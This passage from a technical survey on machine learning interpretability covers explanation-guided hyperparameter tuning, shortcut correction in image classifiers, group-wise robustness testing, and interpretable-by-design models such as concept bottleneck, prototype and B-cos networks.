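They then use Shapley values to divide the total gain among the settings. A setting's Shapley value is the gain from tuning it, averaged over every order in which the developer could tune the settings. Suppose the default in the table is the low learning rate and the small batch. Tuning the learning rate adds 20 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its value is 16. Tuning the batch size adds 8 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 4. The two values sum to the full gain of 20 points, from 70 to 90. If the default is the high learning rate, both values are zero, so the developer would gain nothing by tuning either setting.

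### Showing the direction and the uncertainty

Importance scores don't show a developer whether to raise or lower a setting, a limitation that *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) also points out. A partial dependence plot does show this, because it plots the predicted error for each value of one setting, averaged over many combinations of the other settings.

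These predictions come from a surrogate, a model of how the settings affect the error. Efficient search programs use one to decide what to try next, and they concentrate on promising combinations. The surrogate therefore knows little about the rest, but an ordinary plot gives its guesses there the same weight as its well-supported predictions. To show how far to trust the curve, Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, add a confidence band. If λ is the value of interest and **c**ᵢ is one of *n* combinations of the other settings, they compute

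m(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ m(λ, **c**ᵢ)

s²(λ) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ s²(λ, **c**ᵢ)

where m(λ, **c**ᵢ) is the surrogate's predicted error and s(λ, **c**ᵢ) its uncertainty. Suppose there are two combinations. For the first, which the search has explored well, the surrogate predicts an error of 10 percent with an uncertainty of 1. For the second, which it has hardly explored, the prediction is 20 percent with an uncertainty of 7. The average is 15, and the uncertainty is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the 95 percent band runs from about 5 to 25. The plot is nearly useless, although the surrogate knows a lot about the first combination.

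The remedy is to split the combinations into regions with similar uncertainty and draw a plot for each. In the example, the plot for the first combination would have a band from about 8 to 12. Moosbauer and colleagues tested this on 35 classification tasks, running a search of 200 evaluations on each. In the region around the best combination, six splits narrowed the band at the best value by 51 to 62 percent on average, depending on the setting.

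An ordinary plot can get the direction of a hyperparameter's effect wrong. On the *shuttle* dataset, the overall plot showed the error rising with the maximum number of units in the network's layers, when it actually fell. A developer who trusted the curve would have made the network smaller and less accurate. However, the plot's uncertainty band was wide enough to suggest caution, and the plot for the best region was much more reliable.

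However, a narrower band is not always more accurate. In a test with an artificial function of five settings and a strongly concentrated search, one split made the band 12 percent narrower, but the new estimate fit the true curve slightly worse. Moosbauer and colleagues could check this because they knew the true function, but a developer would have to test a few new combinations of settings in the region.

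Awais and Bekkouch (2021), in *What augmentations are sensitive to hyper-parameters and why?*, applied LIME to training choices instead of words or pixels. They trained 224 networks with different optimizers, training lengths and combinations of nine kinds of image augmentation, such as blurring and rotation. They then used a linear regression to estimate how much each augmentation changed the accuracy and the loss. These estimates may help a developer choose augmentations, but they do not show which parts of a picture any of the networks used, though the name LIME might suggest that they do.

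The same limit applies to functional ANOVA and partial dependence plots. If every network in a search uses the metal letter to detect pneumonia, and the validation images contain it too, a setting that makes the letter easier to learn will look important and beneficial.

### Whether explaining the search improves it

Some evidence suggests that developers can search more efficiently if they know which settings matter. Hutter and colleagues tuned only the three most important of a neural network's eight settings and got good results, often sooner than by tuning all eight. But they had already searched the full space to identify those three. Wever and colleagues compared importance measures by using each one to choose two settings to tune. Their own measure led to better results than functional ANOVA, but they too had calculated importance for the same task they then tuned. They acknowledge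 that it is not yet clear how to use their explanations during a search.

Carrying information over from earlier tasks avoids this problem. In *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*, van Rijn and Hutter (2017) analyzed 250,195 training runs of three older kinds of classifier on 100 datasets. They used functional ANOVA to rank the settings by importance. For each classifier, a few settings explained most of the variance in performance, and these were often the same across datasets. To check the rankings, they fixed one setting at a time at different values and tuned the others. Results were worst when they fixed a setting ranked as important.

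They then used the ten best combinations from each of 99 datasets to estimate which values were likely to work on the remaining one. For all the classifiers, searches that favored these values did significantly better than searches that chose values uniformly. But for support vector machines with one common kernel, the advantage appeared on only 60 percent of the datasets, so a developer could not rely on it for a particular task.

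This is useful evidence for learning from past searches, but it offers little evidence about explanations because the estimates came from lists of successful combinations and did not use the importance scores. The study also did not include deep networks.

### Measuring progress inside the network

Validation scores can hide changes that happen before performance improves. An extreme case is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network soon got every training example right but failed on new pairs for thousands more training steps.

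The researchers worked out how the finished network calculates its answers. It treats numbers like positions on a clock face, where 7 + 8 comes to 3 on a 12-hour clock. It represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, and combines two numbers with identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The score for a possible answer *c* is a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over a few frequencies *w*. Each cosine is highest when *c* is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

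Knowing the circuit, they could measure its growth at earlier points in training. They defined two measures:

- The restricted loss keeps only the parts of the output at the circuit's frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone.
- The excluded loss removes those parts and tests the network on its training examples. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit instead of on memorized answers.

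Both measures changed while the ordinary test loss had barely improved, so the circuit was forming gradually before accuracy jumped. The jump came when the network lost the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the circuit on new pairs.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, drives this last stage. Memorizing many separate answers takes larger weights than the circuit needs, so weight decay favors the circuit. Stronger weight decay made the jump happen earlier, and without weight decay or another such constraint, the network did not grok. A developer who looked only at test accuracy could have stopped training too early or concluded that the settings were wrong, while the internal measures gave a reason to continue.

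But the researchers could calculate these measures only after training the network to the end and identifying its frequencies. Another run with different starting weights can settle on different frequencies, so a developer could not simply reuse the old ones. Calculating such measures would be harder for large language models, because most of their abilities have no known formula to measure against. The result explains why weight decay and longer training helped on this task, but developers of larger models cannot use it to choose how much weight decay to apply or how long to train.

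Developers who already suspect a shortcut can insert the cue into test images at regular points during training and stop earlier if the spurious score starts to rise. This is simpler because it doesn't require understanding the network's circuits.

### Choosing which layers to change

When developers fine-tune or edit a model, the choice of layers is another setting. It seems natural to find where the model stores a fact and change the weights there. Causal tracing is a common way to look for the place:

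1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
2. Add noise to the representation of "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Restore the original activation at one layer and measure how far the probability recovers.
4. Repeat for the other layers. A large recovery suggests that the restored layer carries the fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model predicts where an edit will work. For many facts, they traced which layers of the language model GPT-J seemed to store the fact, then compared this with how well edits to the weights worked at different layers. The tracing results gave essentially no guidance about the best layer to edit, and edits often worked in layers that tracing had not picked out. The researchers also tried other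 goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more certain of it. Tracing results were related to editing success in one of these variants, but even there, the choice of layer predicted success far better.

Tracing may still be accurate, because it measures which activations carry a fact through the model, while an edit succeeds if new weights can produce a different answer. A later layer can overwrite information from an earlier one, so edits at any of several layers can work. To choose a layer, a developer would have done better to try a few on some sample facts and use the best one for the rest.

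*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gives a more favorable result for a different kind of localization. The researchers looked for the components that retrieve facts about a subject, rather than those that restore the answer. Changing these components gave edits that held up better when the wording changed, and made it harder for the model to relearn removed facts. The two studies are compatible because they used different methods to find the components and judged success differently. They suggest that developers should test a localization method on the kind of change they plan to make, including with rephrased questions.

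### Settings and seeds also change the explanation

Using explanations to choose settings is circular, because the settings also affect the explanations. In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to detect attacks in internet traffic records. They ranked the 77 input features with SHAP, then repeated this after changing the batch size, the split between training and test data, or the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights).

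Each change produced a different list of top features. The network with all three changes shared only one top feature with the network where only the optimizer had changed. Performance hardly varied. Accuracy and other standard measures differed by at most 0.1 percent, and a measure better suited to this dataset, where over 99 percent of the records are attacks, differed by at most 2 percent.

But this comparison between settings can't separate their effect from ordinary variation between runs. On the same dataset, the top features also changed substantially when the researchers changed only the random seed. On a second dataset of mobile network traffic, one feature stayed at the top for the neural networks across the seeds the researchers showed, so the instability also depends on the data.

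A changed explanation may also be accurate. In the first dataset, 30 of the 77 features were almost perfectly correlated with at least one other feature. Two networks could use different features from such a pair and perform equally well, so faithful explanations of them would differ. The change may instead occur because SHAP divides credit unreliably between correlated features. The results from Subasi and colleagues show that a single run is a poor basis for choosing a setting, but two datasets are too few to support their conclusion that explanations based on feature importance have no practical value for security experts.

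Suppose a developer measures how much attribution falls on the metal letter for two batch sizes, with three seeds each:

| Batch size | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 31% | 12% | 20% | 21% |
| 512 | 15% | 27% | 18% | 20% |

With only the first seed, the larger batch seems to halve the network's reliance on the letter. Across all the seeds, however, the difference between batch sizes is much smaller than the variation between seeds at the same batch size. Before choosing a setting to reduce this reliance, the developer should check that the difference persists across seeds and confirm it by adding and removing the letter.

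Explanations could help most when several settings have nearly the same validation score, because the resulting networks may still rely on different cues. Choosing by score may even favor a network that relies on a shortcut, as can happen when developers set the weight on an explanation penalty. But the tuning studies above measured success by performance scores, and none tested whether explanations led to a more robust choice among equally accurate networks. So there is very little evidence that explanations improve tuning beyond what validation scores already achieve. A developer who has confirmed a shortcut can address it more directly by tuning on examples where the shortcut fails, if there are enough of them to give a stable score.

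## Testing whether the changed model is more robust

A corrected model can score lower on ordinary test images because it has stopped using a shortcut that still works there. To find out whether a correction worked, a developer needs test images in which the shortcut does not predict the label, accuracy measured separately for each group of images, and a comparison with methods that use no explanations.

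### Accuracy by group

Suppose a developer tests a pneumonia network on 1,000 X-rays. In 900 of them, the metal letter is present when the patient is sick and absent when the patient is healthy. The other 100 show 50 sick patients without the letter and 50 healthy patients with it.

| Test images | Number | Correct before correction | Correct after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter agrees with the diagnosis | 900 | 98% | 94% |
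| Letter conflicts with the diagnosis | 100 | 40% | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 92.2% | 93.1% |

Average accuracy rises by only 0.9 points, even though accuracy on the conflicting images rises by 45 points. If the two groups of 50 do about equally well, worst-group accuracy rises from about 40 to about 85 percent.

Average accuracy can even be higher for the less robust network. The correction lowers accuracy by 4 points on images where the letter agrees and raises it by 45 points where the letter conflicts, so it raises the average only if the letter conflicts in more than 4/49 of the images, or about 8 percent. If it conflicted in 5 percent, the average would fall from 95.1 to 93.6, and a developer who chose by average accuracy would keep the network that relies on the letter.

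Small groups make the result uncertain. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15/50) ≈ 0.05

or 5 points, so the true accuracy in a group that scores about 85 percent could easily be 75 or 95. A gain of 45 points is far too large to be chance, but the developer could not tell a correction that scores 83 from one that scores 87. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,275 images per group. Worst-group accuracy also tends to come out too low, because it is the lowest of several uncertain numbers. If the true accuracy in both groups is 85 percent, the lower of the two measurements will average about 82.

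To fix this, the developer can use a decorrelated test set, which has the same number of images for each combination of label and cue. If the rare combinations are too hard to collect, they can create them by pasting the cue into some images and erasing it from others.

### Cue insertion, other shifts and repeated runs

The groups may differ in other ways besides the cue. Healthy patients with the letter might come from a ward with a different scanner, and the network might fail on them for that reason. The developer should therefore repeat the insertion test that established the shortcut, with a random patch as a control. This test adds and removes the letter in the same images, which keeps everything else constant. If the letter no longer changes the answers but the network still does badly on the conflicting groups, something other than the letter is causing the errors.

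A second test set should change something unrelated to the cue, such as the scanner, the amount of noise or the hospital. Testing on it shows whether the correction made the network worse at handling such changes, and whether any improvement extends to them.

The standard error above accounts only for the choice of test images. Two training runs with different random seeds can also differ by several points, so the developer should train the original and the corrected model several times each and compare the averages. Both models should also get the same amount of hyperparameter tuning, because the best of 50 settings will usually score higher than a single setting.

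### Baselines that use no explanations

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) changes what training minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, while Group DRO minimizes the loss of the group that does worst:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss in group *g*. If one group of 900 images has an average loss of 0.1 and another of 100 has a loss of 2.0, the overall average is only 0.29, but Group DRO tries to reduce the 2.0. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to groups whose losses have been high so far.

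Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that minimizing the loss on the worst group fails when applied naively to large networks. Such a network can memorize its training examples, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves the method little to improve, yet the network still does badly on new examples from the rare groups. With a stronger penalty on large weights, or with training stopped early, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

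Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives the shortcut too much weight in its last layer. The developer retrains only that layer, using a small set with the same number of images from each group. The smallest group limits the size of this set. If only eight images show healthy patients with the letter, the developer can use eight from each of the four groups, 32 in total. Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed the method, recommend using images that were not used to train the network.

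Both baselines require knowing which images contain the cue, and the developer may have learned of the cue from an explanation. Comparing the baselines with explanation-based corrections therefore tests whether explanations also help to remove a shortcut once the developer knows about it.

### Corrections and baselines under realistic tuning

Delzer and Bender made this comparison with very few examples of the rare groups. They used the same five tasks and shortcuts as Bender and colleagues: squares, smiles, blond hair, tissue images and follicles.

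For each of the first four tasks, the researchers built two datasets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the label in 98 percent of the images of both classes, so two groups are rare. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split, so only one group is rare. Each rare group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. The shortcut in the follicle dataset occurs naturally, and the researchers left its proportions unchanged.

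They trained one ResNet-18 network per dataset and applied every method to it. Besides the two baselines, they tested projective compensation, counterfactual knowledge distillation, and a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the artifact direction. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the methods received correct group labels. The last two rows are averages over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | No correction | Counterfactual distillation | Direction penalty | Projective compensation | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
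|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
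| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |
| Mean average group accuracy | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Counterfactual distillation did best on average and the direction penalty came second, but the ranking varied by task. On the asymmetric tissue images, counterfactual distillation reduced the network's worst-group performance, and Group DRO did much better than every explanation-based method. Delzer and Bender examined the generated tissue images but could not find the cause, because judging such images requires a pathologist.

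The conditions put the baselines at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining used images from the original training set, and on most datasets the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so retraining had almost nothing to learn from them. Group DRO, which normally trains a network from scratch, started from the already trained, biased network. Delzer and Bender gave last-layer retraining no extra images because the other methods did not get any, but counterfactual distillation had extra help from a teacher network trained on data without the shortcut.

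The follicle dataset is the fairest test of the baselines, because its smallest group had 93 training images. Last-layer retraining reached an average group accuracy of 82.7 percent on it, compared with 83.9 percent for counterfactual distillation. The test set has only about 150 images, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The study also does not independently confirm counterfactual distillation. Bender is the lead author of the 2025 paper on the method, and the two papers apparently report the same runs, since their results on the follicles and the four symmetric datasets match to the decimal.

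### Choosing settings with two validation images

Tuning was as hard as the correction itself. With two validation images in each of the two rare groups, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A network that is right 60 percent of the time in both groups has a 13 percent chance (0.6⁴) of getting all four images right. If a developer tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 94 percent.

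This affected the methods with many settings most. Projective compensation requires choosing a layer. For blond hair in the asymmetric version, projecting after the first layer gave the highest validation accuracy, but projecting after the sixth did best on the test images. On the follicles, the chosen version scored 76.6 percent, while one that differed only in how the researchers computed the artifact direction would have scored 81.1. Group DRO had one main setting to tune, so a setting was less likely to come out best in validation by chance.

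Chance also affected the results when the group labels came from SpRAy, the clustering of attribution maps, rather than the dataset. On the symmetric squares, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, yet the direction penalty's average group accuracy changed from 79.6 to 86.8 percent. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, especially since the study used only one starting network per dataset.

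SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine datasets. In one of those, only 20 percent of the images it assigned to a rare group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers outlined the clusters by hand, knowing which cue to look for. A developer without that knowledge would probably do worse. With SpRAy's labels, the direction penalty reduced average group accuracy on the follicles from the uncorrected network's 72.5 percent to 68.8 percent.

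### Better maps without better generalization

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that checking whether attribution maps have moved to the right place does not show whether a model is more robust, although they had set out to confirm that it does. Developers may be tempted to use this check instead of group accuracies, which take effort to collect.

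Two X-ray tasks were built with strong shortcuts. The first was to detect an enlarged heart. Its training data came from two collections, and 90 percent of the sick patients were in the same one. The second was to detect pneumonia, and 90 percent of the sick patients in its training data had X-rays taken from the same direction (front or back). Both correlations were reversed in the validation and test images, so a network that relied on the shortcut would tend to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

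Each method received masks of the relevant region during training. For the heart, the mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, and for pneumonia, it consisted of boxes that experts had drawn. The researchers compared five ways to use the masks:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask and trains on the result.
- Activation difference penalizes the distance between the network's internal features for the original image and for the shuffled one.
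- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two sets of features apart, and trains the first to prevent it.
- GradMask penalizes gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the scores for the two classes.
- The last method is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

The table gives the average AUC over ten seeds. "Overlap" is the area shared by the mask and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area they cover. The columns marked "no shortcut" give the AUC when neither the training nor the test data contained the correlation.

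| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Heart: no shortcut | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia: no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
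| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

On the pneumonia task, activation difference raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. A developer who judged the methods by their maps would have rejected the most successful correction. GradMask had one of the highest overlaps, but its AUC was no better than guessing. On the heart task, activation difference greatly improved the maps but raised the AUC by only 0.03.

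One explanation is that the shortcut may also be present inside the mask. X-rays from two hospitals can differ in contrast everywhere, including over the heart, so a network can use the right region and still recognize the hospital. The overlap is also a crude measure on the heart task, because a map can match the circle without highlighting the heart. Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small, their shifts were large, and both realistic tasks were medical.

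In the "no shortcut" columns, where there was nothing to correct, activation difference lowered the AUC on the heart task from 0.93 to 0.63, so wrongly diagnosing a shortcut can greatly reduce a model's performance. Ordinary training on balanced data reached 0.93, far above the 0.77 that the best correction reached on an unbalanced training set of the same size. A developer who can collect the missing combinations should therefore do that before trying a correction.

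The tuning was also easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers chose their settings on validation images with the reversed correlation. A developer with only the original data would not have such images. Even with ten seeds, the 0.07 lead of masked training on the heart task is only about twice its standard error.

### The same masks as a penalty and as training data

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether it matters how training uses the masks. They placed pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST on photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and trained networks to recognize ten kinds of clothing. They added one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the corner, a kind of background, or a color cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the 20,000 training images. In one set of 5,000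 test images the shortcut was random, so it matched 10 percent of the time.

Two methods use the outline of the clothing to create training images. "Sufficiency" also trains the network on copies with the clothing on a plain background. "Uncertainty" trains the network to give all ten classes the same probability when the clothing is covered. Two other methods use the outline as a target for the attribution map. "Invariance" penalizes attribution outside the outline, and "alignment" rewards maps that resemble the outline. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, with five seeds for each setting and ten for the uncorrected networks.

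With random cues, sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two attribution methods raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. Both kinds of method had the same outlines, so the difference comes from how they used them. Sufficiency removes the cue from some training images, so the network has to recognize the clothing without it. An attribution penalty leaves the cue in every image, and the network can lower the penalty by changing its gradients without changing its answers much.

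To measure reliance directly, the researchers showed the networks only the clothing, and then only the cue. They subtracted one accuracy from the other:

Φ = A_clothing − A_cue

If a network's accuracy is 60 percent on the clothing alone and 90 percent on the cue alone, Φ is 60 − 90 = −30. After a successful correction, the accuracies might be 75 and 40 percent, so Φ would be +35. A report must give both accuracies along with Φ, because Φ also rises when both fall and accuracy on the cue falls more. Uncertainty sometimes had this effect. Sufficiency shifted the networks toward the clothing most reliably, at least for the colored square and for strongly correlated backgrounds.

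Removing the background helped much less against the color cast, which also covers the clothing. None of the methods notably improved performance on data without a shortcut. Combining all four did not reliably add their benefits together, and it often reduced accuracy on test images where the shortcut still worked.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether the maps were faithful. They removed pixels step by step, once from the most to the least relevant and once in the opposite order, and recorded whether the prediction stayed the same. If M_i and L_i are 1 while it does and 0 once it changes, the score over *n* steps is

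Σ_i (L_i − M_i)((*n* − *i* + 1)/*n*)³

A faithful map gets a high score because removing its highest-ranked pixels changes the prediction early, while removing its lowest-ranked pixels does not. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02, so the first removals count most.

On the ResNet-18 with the strongest background shortcut, sufficiency increased accuracy and reliance on the clothing, but this score fell for all six attribution methods tested, so a lower score does not mean that the correction failed. The score also cannot replace a robustness test, because a map that highlights the colored square is perfectly faithful if the network relies on the square.

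The reported accuracy gains are probably somewhat too high. According to the main text, the researchers chose each method's weight by its accuracy on the same random-cue test images used for the reported results, although an appendix mentions the validation set. Choosing the best of five weights this way can produce a small gain by chance, which matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8. The outlines were also exact, whereas a person marking real photographs would make mistakes.

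### Which corrections earn their cost

When every group has around a hundred images or more, last-layer retraining is the sensible method to try first. It takes a few epochs (passes over the data), has almost nothing to tune, and performed almost as well as the best method on the follicles. It should do better than in Delzer and Bender's comparison if the developer has some balanced images that the network has never seen. Group DRO took several hundred epochs, and sometimes more than a thousand, but no run took more than two hours on these small datasets.

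When only a handful of rare examples are available, projective compensation is worth trying because it took only one or two minutes. It was the only method that raised both worst-group and average group accuracy on all nine datasets, though in some cases by less than a point. The direction penalty produced larger gains on average, but each epoch took 10 to 100 percent longer than ordinary training, and some runs needed over 200 epochs. Small changes in its settings could also ruin the result, so it makes sense only when there are enough validation images to choose those settings reliably.

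Counterfactual distillation takes the most resources, since it requires a generative model, four generated images for every original, and a teacher to judge them. It is worth using when nobody can label the cue, or when a rare group has no examples, since the other methods in the comparison need some. A developer should first check that the generated images look right to an expert.

When the shortcut cue lies outside the object, the evidence favors using masks to make new training images over using them to penalize attribution. The case for correcting shortcuts with a penalty on attribution maps is weak. The penalty often makes the maps look better, so its failures are harder to notice.

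### Shifts that the test does not cover

Worst-group accuracy measures performance only on the groups the developer defined. Delzer and Bender found two other cues in their data. Some tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in the symmetric training data all of these images showed healthy tissue. In the photographs, SpRAy often grouped people by background color instead of by sex. The researchers had no labels for either cue, so they could not measure how much the networks used them. A network could stop using sex to recognize blond hair, pass the test for that shortcut, and still rely on the background.

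Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. Training on stylized images made networks more robust to noise and blur, but this gives no reason to expect them to ignore a metal letter. Dembinsky and colleagues randomized only the cue they had planted, so their gains do not show how the networks would handle a blurred photograph or a new style of clothing.

A developer should therefore report the result for the known cue separately from the results for each unrelated shift. In the X-ray example, inserting the letter might change 40 percent of the answers before correction and 2 percent after, while accuracy at a third hospital stays at 70 percent. The correction has then worked, and the remaining errors have some other cause, such as a different scanner or a different mix of patients, so more training against the letter would not reduce them.

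## Building models that are readable by design

Correcting a network does not make it readable. If a developer uses projective compensation against the metal letter in a layer whose activations have 512 numbers, the pneumonia network still uses 511 other directions, and the developer can't say what any of them represent. Retraining on balanced data changes more of the weights, but the developer still can't say what the resulting directions represent. To make a model readable, a developer has to restrict how it computes its answers, and different restrictions make different parts of the computation readable.

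### Additive models

An additive model applies a separate function to each input and adds up the results:

f(**x**) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each function depends on a single input, so a developer can draw it as a graph. Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from age, temperature and hospital. The score starts at −3, and an 80-year-old patient with a fever gets 1.5 for age, 1 for temperature and 2 for coming from a hospital that treats many pneumonia cases. The total is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82 percent. The three graphs are the entire model, so the developer can see from them that the hospital counts for more than the fever. The developer can then delete the hospital's function and refit the other two.

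The drawback of an additive model is that no input can change the effect of another, because the model is the functional ANOVA formula without the interaction term. In the earlier example with two learning rates and two batch sizes, its prediction would be off by 2 points for every combination. It does much worse if the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two signs is present, because it can do no better than predict 50 percent every time. Adding functions of two inputs solves this, and people can read these functions as heatmaps, but 30 inputs already form 435 pairs. The design hardly works for images, because the brightness of a single pixel carries little information about the object.

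### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model applies a simple final step to concepts instead of pixels. Koh and colleagues proposed it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It has two stages:

**c** = φ(**x**)

y = ψ(**c**)

The first stage, φ, is an ordinary neural network that assigns a score to each named concept, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. The second stage, ψ, computes the answer from those scores alone. A linear ψ is an additive model whose inputs are concepts.

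Someone has to label the concepts in the training data. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) lists three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, ψ learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that φ produces. In joint training, both stages learn together from one combined loss. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) points out that independent training gives ψ true concept values during training but estimated probabilities in use. Joint training avoids this mismatch, but the loss on the final answer can then make the concept scores carry extra information, which is one source of leakage.

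A user can correct a concept and see the answer change. Suppose ψ computes a pneumonia score from two concepts:

z = −2 + 4 · (clouded lung) + 1 · (fluid around the lung)

For one X-ray, φ gives the clouded lung a probability of 0.2 and the fluid 0.1. The score is −2 + 0.8 + 0.1 = −1.1, and the probability of pneumonia is 25 percent. A radiologist who sees that the lung is clearly clouded sets the first concept to 1. The score becomes −2 + 4 + 0.1 = 2.1, and the probability rises to 89 percent. Some models pass on raw scores instead of probabilities, so no number obviously means "present". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that the usual practice is then to insert the 95th percentile of the concept's scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

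In the example, the fluid score stayed at 0.1 even though a clouded lung may make fluid more likely. When concepts are correlated like this, a user may have to correct several of them. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods that adjust the remaining concepts after each correction. It also describes how to turn one layer of a finished network into a bottleneck using only a small set of concept labels, which makes the design more practical.

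Koh and colleagues report that bottleneck models are about as accurate as ordinary networks, and substantially more accurate when people correct the concept scores. They also found that models guided toward the right concepts can be more robust when the data change. But only ψ is readable. If φ scores the lung as clouded because of the metal letter, the radiologist sees the wrong score but not its cause. Correcting the score doesn't change any weights, so the model will make the same mistake on the next X-ray with that letter.

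### Prototype networks

A prototype network bases its answer on how closely parts of an image resemble parts of training images. An ordinary network turns each region of the image into a list of numbers. The model compares these lists with learned prototypes, usually several for each class, and a linear layer adds up the similarities. During training, the developer replaces each prototype with the list from the most similar region of a training image, so people can look at that region.

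For example, a bird classifier might find a similarity of 0.9 to a cardinal's head in one training image, with a weight of 3, and 0.5 to a cardinal's wing in another, with a weight of 2. The score for "cardinal" is then 2.7 + 1.0 = 3.7. A user can see which training images the answer depends on and how much each one counts. However, evidence that resembles no prototype cannot affect the answer. The ordinary network that computes the similarities also remains opaque, so two regions may match for reasons that a person looking at them would not guess. *COMIX* (2025) combines prototypes with B-cos layers, which let users trace a score back to the pixels.

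### B-cos networks

For any single image, a network with the standard ReLU activation function behaves like one linear step, so a list of pixel weights can summarize its computation accurately. However, people can rarely make sense of those weights, and methods that produce better-looking explanation maps often do so by being less faithful to the model. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) therefore redesigned the network, rather than the explanation method, to make the exact summary readable.

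An ordinary neuron multiplies the length of its input, the length of its weight vector and the cosine of the angle θ between them. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(**x**; **w**) = ‖**x**‖ · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

Suppose the weights are **w** = (1, 0) and B = 2. The input (4, 3) has length 5 and a cosine of 0.8 with **w**, so the output is 5 × 0.8² = 3.2, where a linear neuron would give 4. For (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8 instead of 3. The output falls faster than a linear neuron's as the input turns away from the weights, and it reaches its maximum only when the input and weights point in the same direction. Because training rewards a high score for the correct class, the weights come to resemble the image patterns that identify that class.

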